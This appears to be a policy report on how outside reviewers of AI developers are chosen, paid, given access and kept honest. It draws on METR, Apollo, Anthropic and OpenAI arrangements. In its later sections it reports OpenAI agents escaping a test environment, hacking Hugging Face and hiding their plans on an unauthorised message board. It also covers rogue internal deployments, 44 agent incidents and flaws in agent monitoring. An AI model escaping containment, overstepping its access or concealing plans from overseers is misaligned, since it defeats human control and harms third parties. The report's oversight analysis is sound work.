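An outside reviewer has less of a conflict of interest than a developer because it has no advertising business to protect and may have no shareholders. Fiduciary duty therefore suits a reviewer better, at least if someone other than the developer chooses and pays the reviewer. But imposing the duty on either one could make a government complacent. If a loyal reviewer watches each developer, the government might decide that it needs no powers of its own, even though a reviewer with a duty to warn users still could not order a repair.

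Under Balkin's proposal, an information fiduciary would owe loyalty to its end users. This leaves out a loan applicant whose data a bank feeds into a model, because the applicant is not the developer's user. A reviewer's duty could cover such people if a statute named them as beneficiaries of the reviewer's work.

### Whom today's AI reviewers serve

Classifications of AI reviewers usually start from the reviewer's ties to the developer. In the conventional scheme, as Raji and colleagues describe it, a company conducts *first-party* audits of its own products, a customer or its contractor conducts *second-party* audits, and supposedly independent outsiders conduct *third-party* audits. They note that the company may hire the third party itself, as Facebook did when it engaged a non-profit to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues,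 2024) separates outsiders whom the developer selects or pays from those who are independent of it.

These schemes help predict whether a reviewer will favour the developer, but they don't show whether the reviewer owes users anything. The table instead classifies reviewers by their usual legal duties, assuming no special contract or statute changes them.

| Reviewer | Whom it legally serves | Position of a user if the reviewer stays silent |
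|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal auditors and safety staff | The developer | No claim against the staff, but perhaps one against the developer |
| Non-profit evaluator under an access agreement, such as METR | Its own charitable purposes, within the limits of the agreement | Probably no claim |
| Consultant whom the developer hires | The developer, as its client | Probably no claim |
| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Its government | Can complain to elected representatives |
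| Regulator | The public, in the way a statute defines | Can sometimes ask a court to review the regulator's decisions |
| Academic researcher or journalist | An employer, if anyone | No claim |
| Tester whom a customer hires | That customer | The customer can sue for careless work; other users usually cannot |

None of these roles normally makes the reviewer a fiduciary for users in general. METR may well care more about the public than many professional fiduciaries care about their clients, but users cannot legally hold it to that. The directors of an American charity owe duties to the charity and its purposes, and enforcement usually falls to a state's attorney general. Customers' own testers come closest to serving a principal, but a developer is less likely to show its internal records to them than to any of the other reviewers.

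A reviewer can report to others as well as its employer. Staff at Huawei's own centre in Banbury, for example, reported to the British government and the telecoms operators too. An agreement could require a developer's internal reviewers, or an evaluator working in its offices, to report serious faults to someone who represents users.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies handle the most sensitive work themselves, including tests that need white-box or grey-box access, and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. They base the recommendation on nine American inspection systems, including those for aviation and nuclear security, but did not measure which work best. Public inspectors would at least have no private client to favour. But individuals would have little recourse if the inspectors failed,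 as with bank examiners.

Brundage and colleagues prefer to hold private auditors to account through a public body rather than through lawsuits by users. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the organisation that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with power to withdraw their accreditation. They also want *safe harbours*, rules that protect auditors from some legal claims if they act in good faith and follow best practice. This protection should not leave a "liability gap", where a fault harms people and nobody is responsible. One way to avoid this would be to protect auditors from claims over honest mistakes but keep the developer fully liable for its system.

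A safe harbour of this kind is compatible with a limited duty of loyalty. Reviewers could lose protection for hiding a conflict of interest, taking a secret payment or knowingly concealing a serious fault, but not for failing to notice one. This would keep the part of fiduciary law that deals with dishonesty and remove most of the liability that might deter honest reviewers.

Lawmakers could also model the reviewer's duties on those of a bond trustee, which grow when something goes wrong. In the example of the leaking assistant, the reviewer would start with an ordinary promise of confidentiality and tell only the developer about the leak. If the developer did not fix it within two weeks, the reviewer would have to tell every bank to switch the assistant off, without revealing the phrase that triggers the leak. The developer would know the deadline from the start, and a reviewer that let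 it pass without telling the banks would be accountable to them.

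## What keeps reviewers honest when the developer chooses them and controls their access?

A duty of loyalty deters a reviewer from hiding a fault only if someone might find out. Developers have more immediate influence because they usually decide whom to invite, what reviewers may see and whether to invite them back, and some also pay them. A reviewer who reports a serious fault can therefore lose a lot that they might have kept by leaving it out.

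### When silence suits both sides

Economists speak of *collusion* when an inspector and the party under inspection both gain by hiding something from the people who rely on the inspection. Suppose a developer loses *L* if a reviewer reports a fault. It would give up anything less than *L* to prevent the report, but only part of what it gives up benefits the reviewer. A $1 million contract for consulting that the developer doesn't need might bring the reviewer $200,000 in profit. Let *k* be the share that reaches the reviewer, and let *c* be what the reviewer expects to lose by staying silent, for example because the fault may come to light later and damage its reputation. No deal can benefit both sides when

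c ≥ k × L

In the first deterrence example, the developer had to lose about $37 million for review to deter it. If *k* is a fifth, the reviewer could gain up to $7.4 million by staying silent, almost 15 times the $500,000 it might charge for a basic audit. Principals can make silence more costly for the reviewer, or make favours harder to deliver, for instance by banning side contracts. But a bigger penalty for the developer makes collusion more tempting, because the reviewer's silence is worth more to the developer. With the $111 million loss from the veto example, the reviewer could gain up to $22 million.

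The prospect of repeat business can make a reviewer gentler, even if the developer never offers a bribe or makes a threat. Suppose a firm makes $1 million a year from reviewing one developer, and the developer renews the contract each year with a probability of 90%. The firm can expect nine more years of work. If a critical report lowers the chance of the next renewal to 60%, the firm can expect only six, so the report costs it $3 million. The firm's staff may not notice that this has affected their reviews.

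### Checking the checker

One remedy is to have a second reviewer repeat some of the first one's work. If the second reviewer re-examines one review in five and would find a hidden fault 60% of the time, a first reviewer that hides a fault has a 12% chance of being caught. To outweigh the $3 million it loses by being critical, being caught would have to cost it $25 million, and a small evaluator doesn't have that much to lose. If the developer had less say over renewals and criticism cost the reviewer only $300,000, a penalty of $2.5 million would be enough. Re-checks therefore work much better when the reviewer has little to fear from the developer.

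Whoever commissions the reviews can test a reviewer's honesty by mixing models with known faults among the real ones and checking whether the reviewer reports those faults. An honest reviewer who detects 60% of faults would miss all five planted faults only about 1% of the time, while one who never reports anything would miss all five every time. This test doesn't require trusting a second or third reviewer, who may be no more honest than the first, because the person who planted the faults already knows the right answers.

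Planted faults work better against laziness than against collusion. A developer that knows which faults are planted can tell a friendly reviewer to report those and ignore the rest. So the developer's staff who deal with the reviewer must not know, which is hard to arrange if the developer has to make the altered copies itself. The test is also less reliable when the faults are hard to find. On the hardest models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, AI auditors succeeded only 22% of the time. An honest reviewer with that success rate would miss all five planted faults more than a quarter of the time, and it would take about 18 planted faults to expose a dishonest reviewer as reliably as in the first example.

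In financial auditing, a permanent body oversees the auditors of public companies. Congress created it, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. The PCAOB could not inspect every auditor, and most of those it could not inspect audited foreign companies registered with the American securities regulator. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors open to PCAOB inspection did better audits than those it was not allowed to inspect. This is some evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work, though the study was not an experiment, and auditors in countries that keep out American inspectors may do worse work for other reasons.

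### Evidence on payment and choice

The best evidence on payment comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Raji and colleagues report that audits were more accurate when the auditors' fees came from a common pool distributed by the government instead of from the firm under audit. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and had some of their work re-checked, so it can't show how much payment alone contributed. Most claims about AI are also harder to re-check than pollution readings, because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a danger sign.

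Letting developers choose their reviewers can also make reviews more lenient. Research on car inspections found that owners who could pick their inspector chose lenient ones and were significantly less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their car. Suppose five reviewers would report a certain fault with probabilities of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. Picking a reviewer by lottery gives a 50% chance that the fault is reported, but a developer that wants a lenient review would pick the first reviewer and reduce that chance to 20%. Strict reviewers then lose business and have a reason to become more lenient, so the average may fall over time.

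A reviewer may also hope to sell the developer something else. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Raji and colleagues describe a widespread view that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. They also cite Causholli and others (2014), who found lower-quality audits where clients seemed willing to buy other services from the auditor later. Murphy and Sandino (2009) found that pay consultants who also sold a company other services recommended higher salaries for its chief executive. But another study found that the prospect of further sales did not affect the quality of the independent expert reports that takeover targets receive.

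### Who pays AI reviewers

METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR acknowledges that this free use and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question have close personal relationships with AI company employees.

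David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but not friendships or donors who hold shares in a developer.

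Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, is to work inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work directly, citing its importance and urgency. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and NPR adds that this partnership promotes companies' use of Anthropic's tools. Neither company's press release about the evaluation work mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

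The joint business raises *k* in the collusion condition, though this doesn't mean that Faculty's staff will hide anything. Anthropic could reward Accenture for a gentle review by sending it customers, at little cost to itself, and an outsider could not tell this from normal business. A harsh review that put companies off Anthropic's models could also reduce Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic did nothing in return.

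AI reviewers are very small compared with the companies they review. METR has raised $71 million in commitments, up from contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 according to CNBC (2026), but it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading AI companies have thousands. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their joint effort over five years, or about $200 million a year. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, grew from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

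Donations give METR some protection from pressure by developers, who can't cut its income. But some other evaluators have less access to philanthropy, and those run as businesses need customers. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. This lets it raise money from investors, who may want it to earn revenue from the developers it assesses.

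### Who chooses, and what a critic can lose

In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. A company has good reason to refuse someone who might pass secrets to a rival. But it could use the same power to keep out a persistent investigator, and the assessing organisation would have to decide whether to give up the whole project over one person.

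Access is probably the most valuable thing a developer can withhold. Without it, an evaluator can still test public models but can't investigate internal ones, though investigating them may be the main reason it exists. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access comes at a cost. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face have acknowledged that they wrote their report differently for fear of discouraging future invitations.

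A developer can also reduce access without ending it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four, according to a disclosure cited by NPR. AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio used for the disclosure, states an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR the companies can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that objects can withdraw, but the developer may then release the model without that evaluation.

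Anthropic's three access tiers create a subtler incentive for reviewers to be lenient. Evaluators on the first tier get narrow assignments and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those on the higher tiers see more and can publish without it. SecureBio is on the first tier and is reviewing part of Anthropic's own risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and broader publication rights after that review. Extending trust gradually to people who will handle secrets is reasonable, but the incentive would be weaker if promotion depended only on how well SecureBio protected confidential information, and if someone outside Anthropic made the decision.

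Developers also worry that embedded evaluators could carry ideas to competitors. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer. In the renewal example, losing a client would be a setback for a firm with five clients but could close a firm with only one.

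Developers can offer reviewers far more money than a fee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners value the company's independence. But other evaluators might hope for a similar offer, and no rule about fees would remove that hope.

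There is evidence that critics can keep their access. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report, but in October Anthropic still gave METR more access than any other evaluator. OpenAI chose METR as an assessor less than three months after METR helped publish an embarrassing account of the Hugging Face attack. However, METR is the best-known evaluator, and both companies had publicly promised to admit outsiders, so dropping it would have attracted attention. A developer could drop a smaller evaluator much more quietly.

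### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and by October there were more than 200. AFP quotes three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

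- No leading AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The signatories also want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation, Reuters reports.

As far as anyone has reported, Accenture meets the first condition. It appears to fail the second, unless its joint business group with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. METR seems to meet all three, as long as free tokens are not a reward for favourable findings.

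The third condition is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because no developer would sign a contract that pays more for a favourable report. But a reviewer on a fixed fee can still lose its next contract over an unfavourable one. In the renewal example, the fee for the current review doesn't depend on the findings, but a critical report costs the firm $3 million. The three ownership and payment conditions would also allow a developer to choose its own reviewer. Protection from retaliation would be stronger if it included a right to finish a review and a promise of future access. Otherwise a developer can retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back, and the evaluator would struggle to prove why.

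### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers depend on a developer's staff to explain records and to mention what the records leave out. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the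 ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

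OpenAI says that all three fired researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also said the company normally keeps employment matters private, and they did not describe the breach. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals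 when NPR asked.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence of serious leaks that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, and sharing material beyond what an agreement allows would be a breach even if the recipient was a trusted evaluator. Or it may have used minor violations as a pretext. Balesni and Korbak both feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead announced new assessments by METR in November, which counts a little in its favour.

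The effect on colleagues is much the same whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know which conversation Korbak lost his job over can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. CNBC reports that Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he has an obvious interest in the dispute. But if staff are even slightly more reluctant to volunteer information, a reviewer may miss a fault that appears in no document, and neither the reviewer nor the public would know.

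### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

| Remedy | Evidence from other fields | Situation in AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of reviewers | Part of the Gujarat trial; car owners who can choose prefer lenient inspectors | Developers choose |
| Pooled funding | Part of the Gujarat trial | Proposed; Anthropic supports it for the long term |
| Ban on other business with the developer | Several studies in favour, at least one finding no effect on quality | The September letter asks for it; Anthropic and Accenture have other business |
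| Inspection of the reviewers | Better audits by firms the PCAOB can inspect | Proposed |
| Rotation of reviewers | Mixed | No agreed rule |
| Several reviewers at once | Mainly theory | OpenAI has four, with different tasks |
| Protection for staff who talk to reviewers | Indirect, from audits where managers screened interviews | METR has proposed private interviews |

Random assignment needs enough reviewers to choose from. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, and most of them specialise. If only two can test a model for biological risks, a lottery between them achieves little. Random assignment would be more useful for work that many firms can do, such as checking incident records. Fathom wants the government to license verification organisations. Licensing would exclude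 incompetent ones, but developers who could still choose among the rest could look for the most lenient, as car owners do among testing stations.

Pooled funding requires fewer reviewers and has the support of some developers. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the leading AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. No single developer could then punish a reviewer by withholding payment. But the companies share an interest in cheap and lenient reviews, so the fund would need managers they don't appoint. The fund also wouldn't stop a developer from refusing access to a reviewer it disliked, so someone else needs the right to decide who gets access. Choosing reviewers by lottery but having developers pay them directly would leave reviewers worried about their fees.

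Rotating reviewers is attractive because familiarity makes them lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. But the evidence for mandatory rotation is weaker. American law requires companies to rotate the lead partner on their audit, and one study found relatively few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change. New reviewers also have to learn how the company works. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks to AI research at Anthropic several times as it learned more, so reviewers who were replaced every year might never learn enough to form a sound view. Replacing the head of the team but keeping the organisation would be a reasonable compromise.

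Having several reviewers makes collusion harder, since the developer has to keep all of them quiet. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of hiding a certain fault and decide independently, all three will hide it only one time in eight. This works only if they examine the same thing. OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different tasks, so if Apollo Research left out a problem with the training incentives it studies, Goodfire might never encounter it. Anthropic expects AI companies to work with several evaluators at once in the long term, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Some overlap between the evaluators' tasks would let them check each other, though they would duplicate some work.

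Protection for staff has the least direct evidence, but some evidence shows what can happen when managers control interviews. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers audits that omitted several major violations. Its author partly blamed managers who screened the information and interviews the auditors received. METR's proposal for private interviews would address this directly. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

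This rule guards against publishing office gossip as fact. But asking OpenAI to confirm a claim may reveal who made it, especially if only a few people knew. Employees have reason to worry about that after the October dismissals. Reviewers could reduce the risk by seeking supporting documents before taking a claim to the company. Developers could give staff written rules on what they may tell reviewers, let reviewers choose whom to interview, and have someone outside the company hear any dispute over whether an employee said too much.

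## What access have AI companies given, and what did the reviews change?

A reviewer's agreement with the developer contains the terms that shape the reviewer's incentives. Outsiders seldom saw these agreements until November 2025, when OpenAI published parts of its contracts with reviewers. Over the next year, reviewers gained deeper access and usually more freedom to publish, though progress was uneven.

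The effects of the reviews are harder to determine. A company that tightens its security after a scandal might have done so without a review. The best evidence that a review changed a developer's behavior is that the developer fixed a specific fault it first learned about from the reviewer. General promises to improve are much weaker evidence, especially if the developer had other reasons to make them.

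### What OpenAI's assessors signed in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Some organisations run their own tests on a model before its release. Others check the methods OpenAI used in its tests. Individual experts try the model on tasks from their field and score how much it helps.

Assessors could get early versions of a model, some of OpenAI's own results and, where a test required it, a version with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could read the raw chain of thought. All of them signed non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and it says no payment depends on the results.

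Under the contract excerpts, an assessor could publish its work for research or education only after OpenAI approved it in writing. OpenAI says it checks such work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal.

The contract also treated the outputs of any unreleased model, and anything the assessor discovered by using it, as confidential. An assessor that found a fault in March in a model due for release in June would need OpenAI's permission to publish the finding before June. If OpenAI kept the model for internal use, the finding could stay confidential much longer. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

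Even the terms of the agreement were confidential, so an assessor that felt constrained by them could not simply quote them to its readers. Under these terms, OpenAI largely controlled the chance that a finding would reach someone outside the company who could act on it (*r* in the deterrence condition).

A review can still lead to changes under such terms. Before releasing gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious user could do with the weights. Outside assessors spent several weeks examining the method and results and recommended improvements. OpenAI changed the final training procedure and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

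OpenAI compiled this list itself, but the list links specific changes to specific advice, which is possible for few other reviews. The assessors improved a test, but they may not have improved the model. The test mattered a lot for gpt-oss because OpenAI could not recall the released weights if it had underestimated the danger.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the companies rather than one particular model and did not time the work around a release.

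Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which of their non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

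None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after reading their comments. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. The report also documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

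Any company could leave the pilot before approving its information for the report, and the public would not learn that it had taken part. Suppose 100 companies join such a review, 30 of them have a serious problem, and 15 of those 30 leave. The share with a serious problem falls from 30% to 18% (15 of the remaining 85), so the industry looks considerably safer than it is. With four companies, the distortion could be larger or absent, and readers cannot tell which.

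METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly to preserve those relationships, and it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have made it easier for rivals to take part, but a bank choosing between two of the four companies could learn little from the report about which was safer.

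METR's summary lists no repairs that the companies made as a result. They may have acted on their private reports, but outsiders can't check. The clearest change was in the terms, since four leading developers accepted a public report they could not veto. But in June, OpenAI's staff still had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, so the older terms continued to apply to at least some tests of individual models.

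### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most powerful AI systems had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. METR soon published a proposal for independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the most serious incidents of this kind, The Decoder reports. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to find out why the agents misbehaved as well as what they did.

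The investigation that followed was much narrower. OpenAI gave three researchers access: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation for Redwood Research (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

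The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone noticing. A reviewer who sees only the last week can describe the attack in detail but is unlikely to find out which earlier warnings staff missed.

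OpenAI first planned for two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have had to rely on records they knew were incomplete. Their complaint therefore improved the evidence, and OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back.

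The ban on queries did more lasting damage. A transcript shows what an agent did and how it explained its actions at the time. Researchers normally find out what caused the behaviour by changing one condition and running the model again. For instance, if agents stopped attacking other computers once the test no longer produced a score, the score was probably part of the motive. In its proposal, METR also asked whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is very hard to tell from old transcripts.

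Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their admission that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis, which used models similar to those in the incident, was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Such errors are worse than random ones because this kind of analysis is most likely to miss misconduct where the agent gave the most persuasive excuse for it, and analyzing more transcripts the same way would not help much.

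The outside report was still the fullest public account of the attack. Its 91 pages described how the agents planned the hack on an unauthorised message board and tried to keep their plans secret. OpenAI's own 38-page report, released at the same time, covered the whole two months in less depth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left out any real reflection on the company's safety culture, while the outside report shocked him.

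METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually received. They also said that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

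The admitted pressure was towards a gentler report, so the criticisms that remain are probably at least as serious as they sound. Readers can infer less from the absence of a criticism than they could in a report by people with nothing to lose. Outsiders can't tell how large the effect was, and changes in emphasis matter because many readers see only the summary.

OpenAI published its own report along with a plan to strengthen its security and incident response. The investigators may have influenced the plan during their visits, but it was probably mostly a response to the attack, since OpenAI had strong reasons to improve its security after its agents attacked another company.

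The review more clearly changed what other people knew. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged in September to admit outside evaluators, after details of the attack had alarmed the AI field. METR and Redwood supplied many of those details, so their report may well have contributed to the pledge. But Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, which gave OpenAI another reason to act.

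### Three weeks and a private report

METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on the company's devices, which never left the building.

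METR and Redwood had to accept tight limits on publication in this pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently tell readers about those redactions, as they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. A reviewer can gain access and lose freedom to publish in the same agreement, so counting only one would misrepresent progress.

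The researchers found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected safeguards in use. This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of a review leading to repairs, because the repairs matched specific findings. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, so it might have found some of the weaknesses itself, though perhaps later.

METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. If the fixes work, the pilot's report has protected people who will never read it, much as a bank examiner's confidential letter can protect depositors. If the fixes don't work, outsiders may be worse off than before, because they now think the problem is solved. Repeating the original tests would take little effort and show whether the fixes work. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring, and a retest would fit naturally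 into it.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them employee-like access. Independent evaluation was one of four safety measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed at the end of the month. The accord didn't specify how to conduct the evaluations.

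Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if developers ignore the findings when making decisions. Apollo proposed that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or disprove them.

In negotiations, the companies offered less than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The talks also covered having a developer's own employees watch the evaluators work, to stop secrets reaching rivals. By 8 October, according to one of the sources, Anthropic had changed its position in some of its talks.

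Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

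The disagreement may partly be about what counts as editorial control. A company that cannot block a report can still remove most of what makes it convincing. Suppose a reviewer writes that a developer's monitoring failed in 12 of 200 tests because staff had switched it off at weekends. If the developer has the right to redact any non-public information, it could reduce this to a statement that the monitoring sometimes failed. Readers would still learn that it failed, but not how serious the failure was or whether someone was to blame.

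Narrow categories for redaction and a right to object in public both help with this. The reviewer in the example could say that the developer had removed the failure rate and the cause, and that the failure rate was not a trade secret. Customers could then ask the developer for the failure rate.

Reuters published its story after Anthropic had changed its position, so the publicity cannot explain the change unless Anthropic already knew that Reuters was asking questions. The September pledge probably made strict control hard to defend, and more than 200 AI researchers have signed the open letter on evaluators' independence. The evaluators may also have bargained well.

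### Anthropic's three levels and OpenAI's four agreements

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company thinks an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence from the developer, enough access and the freedom to publish. The expertise should include noticing when a test has failed, for example because the model only pretended to share its developer's aims. An evaluator at the first of Anthropic's three levels does not yet fully meet these standards, since it still needs the company's approval to publish.

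OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The terms of OpenAI's agreements vary a great deal, while Anthropic's are at least sorted into levels.

| Arrangement | Reviewer | Scope | Who decides on publication | Redactions |
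|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level | SecureBio | Narrow tasks; now the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic can settle them through its approval |
| Anthropic, second level | None named | More information than at the first level | Reviewer | Allowed, but the reviewer can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third level | METR, with six staff | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Reviewer | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can challenge them publicly |
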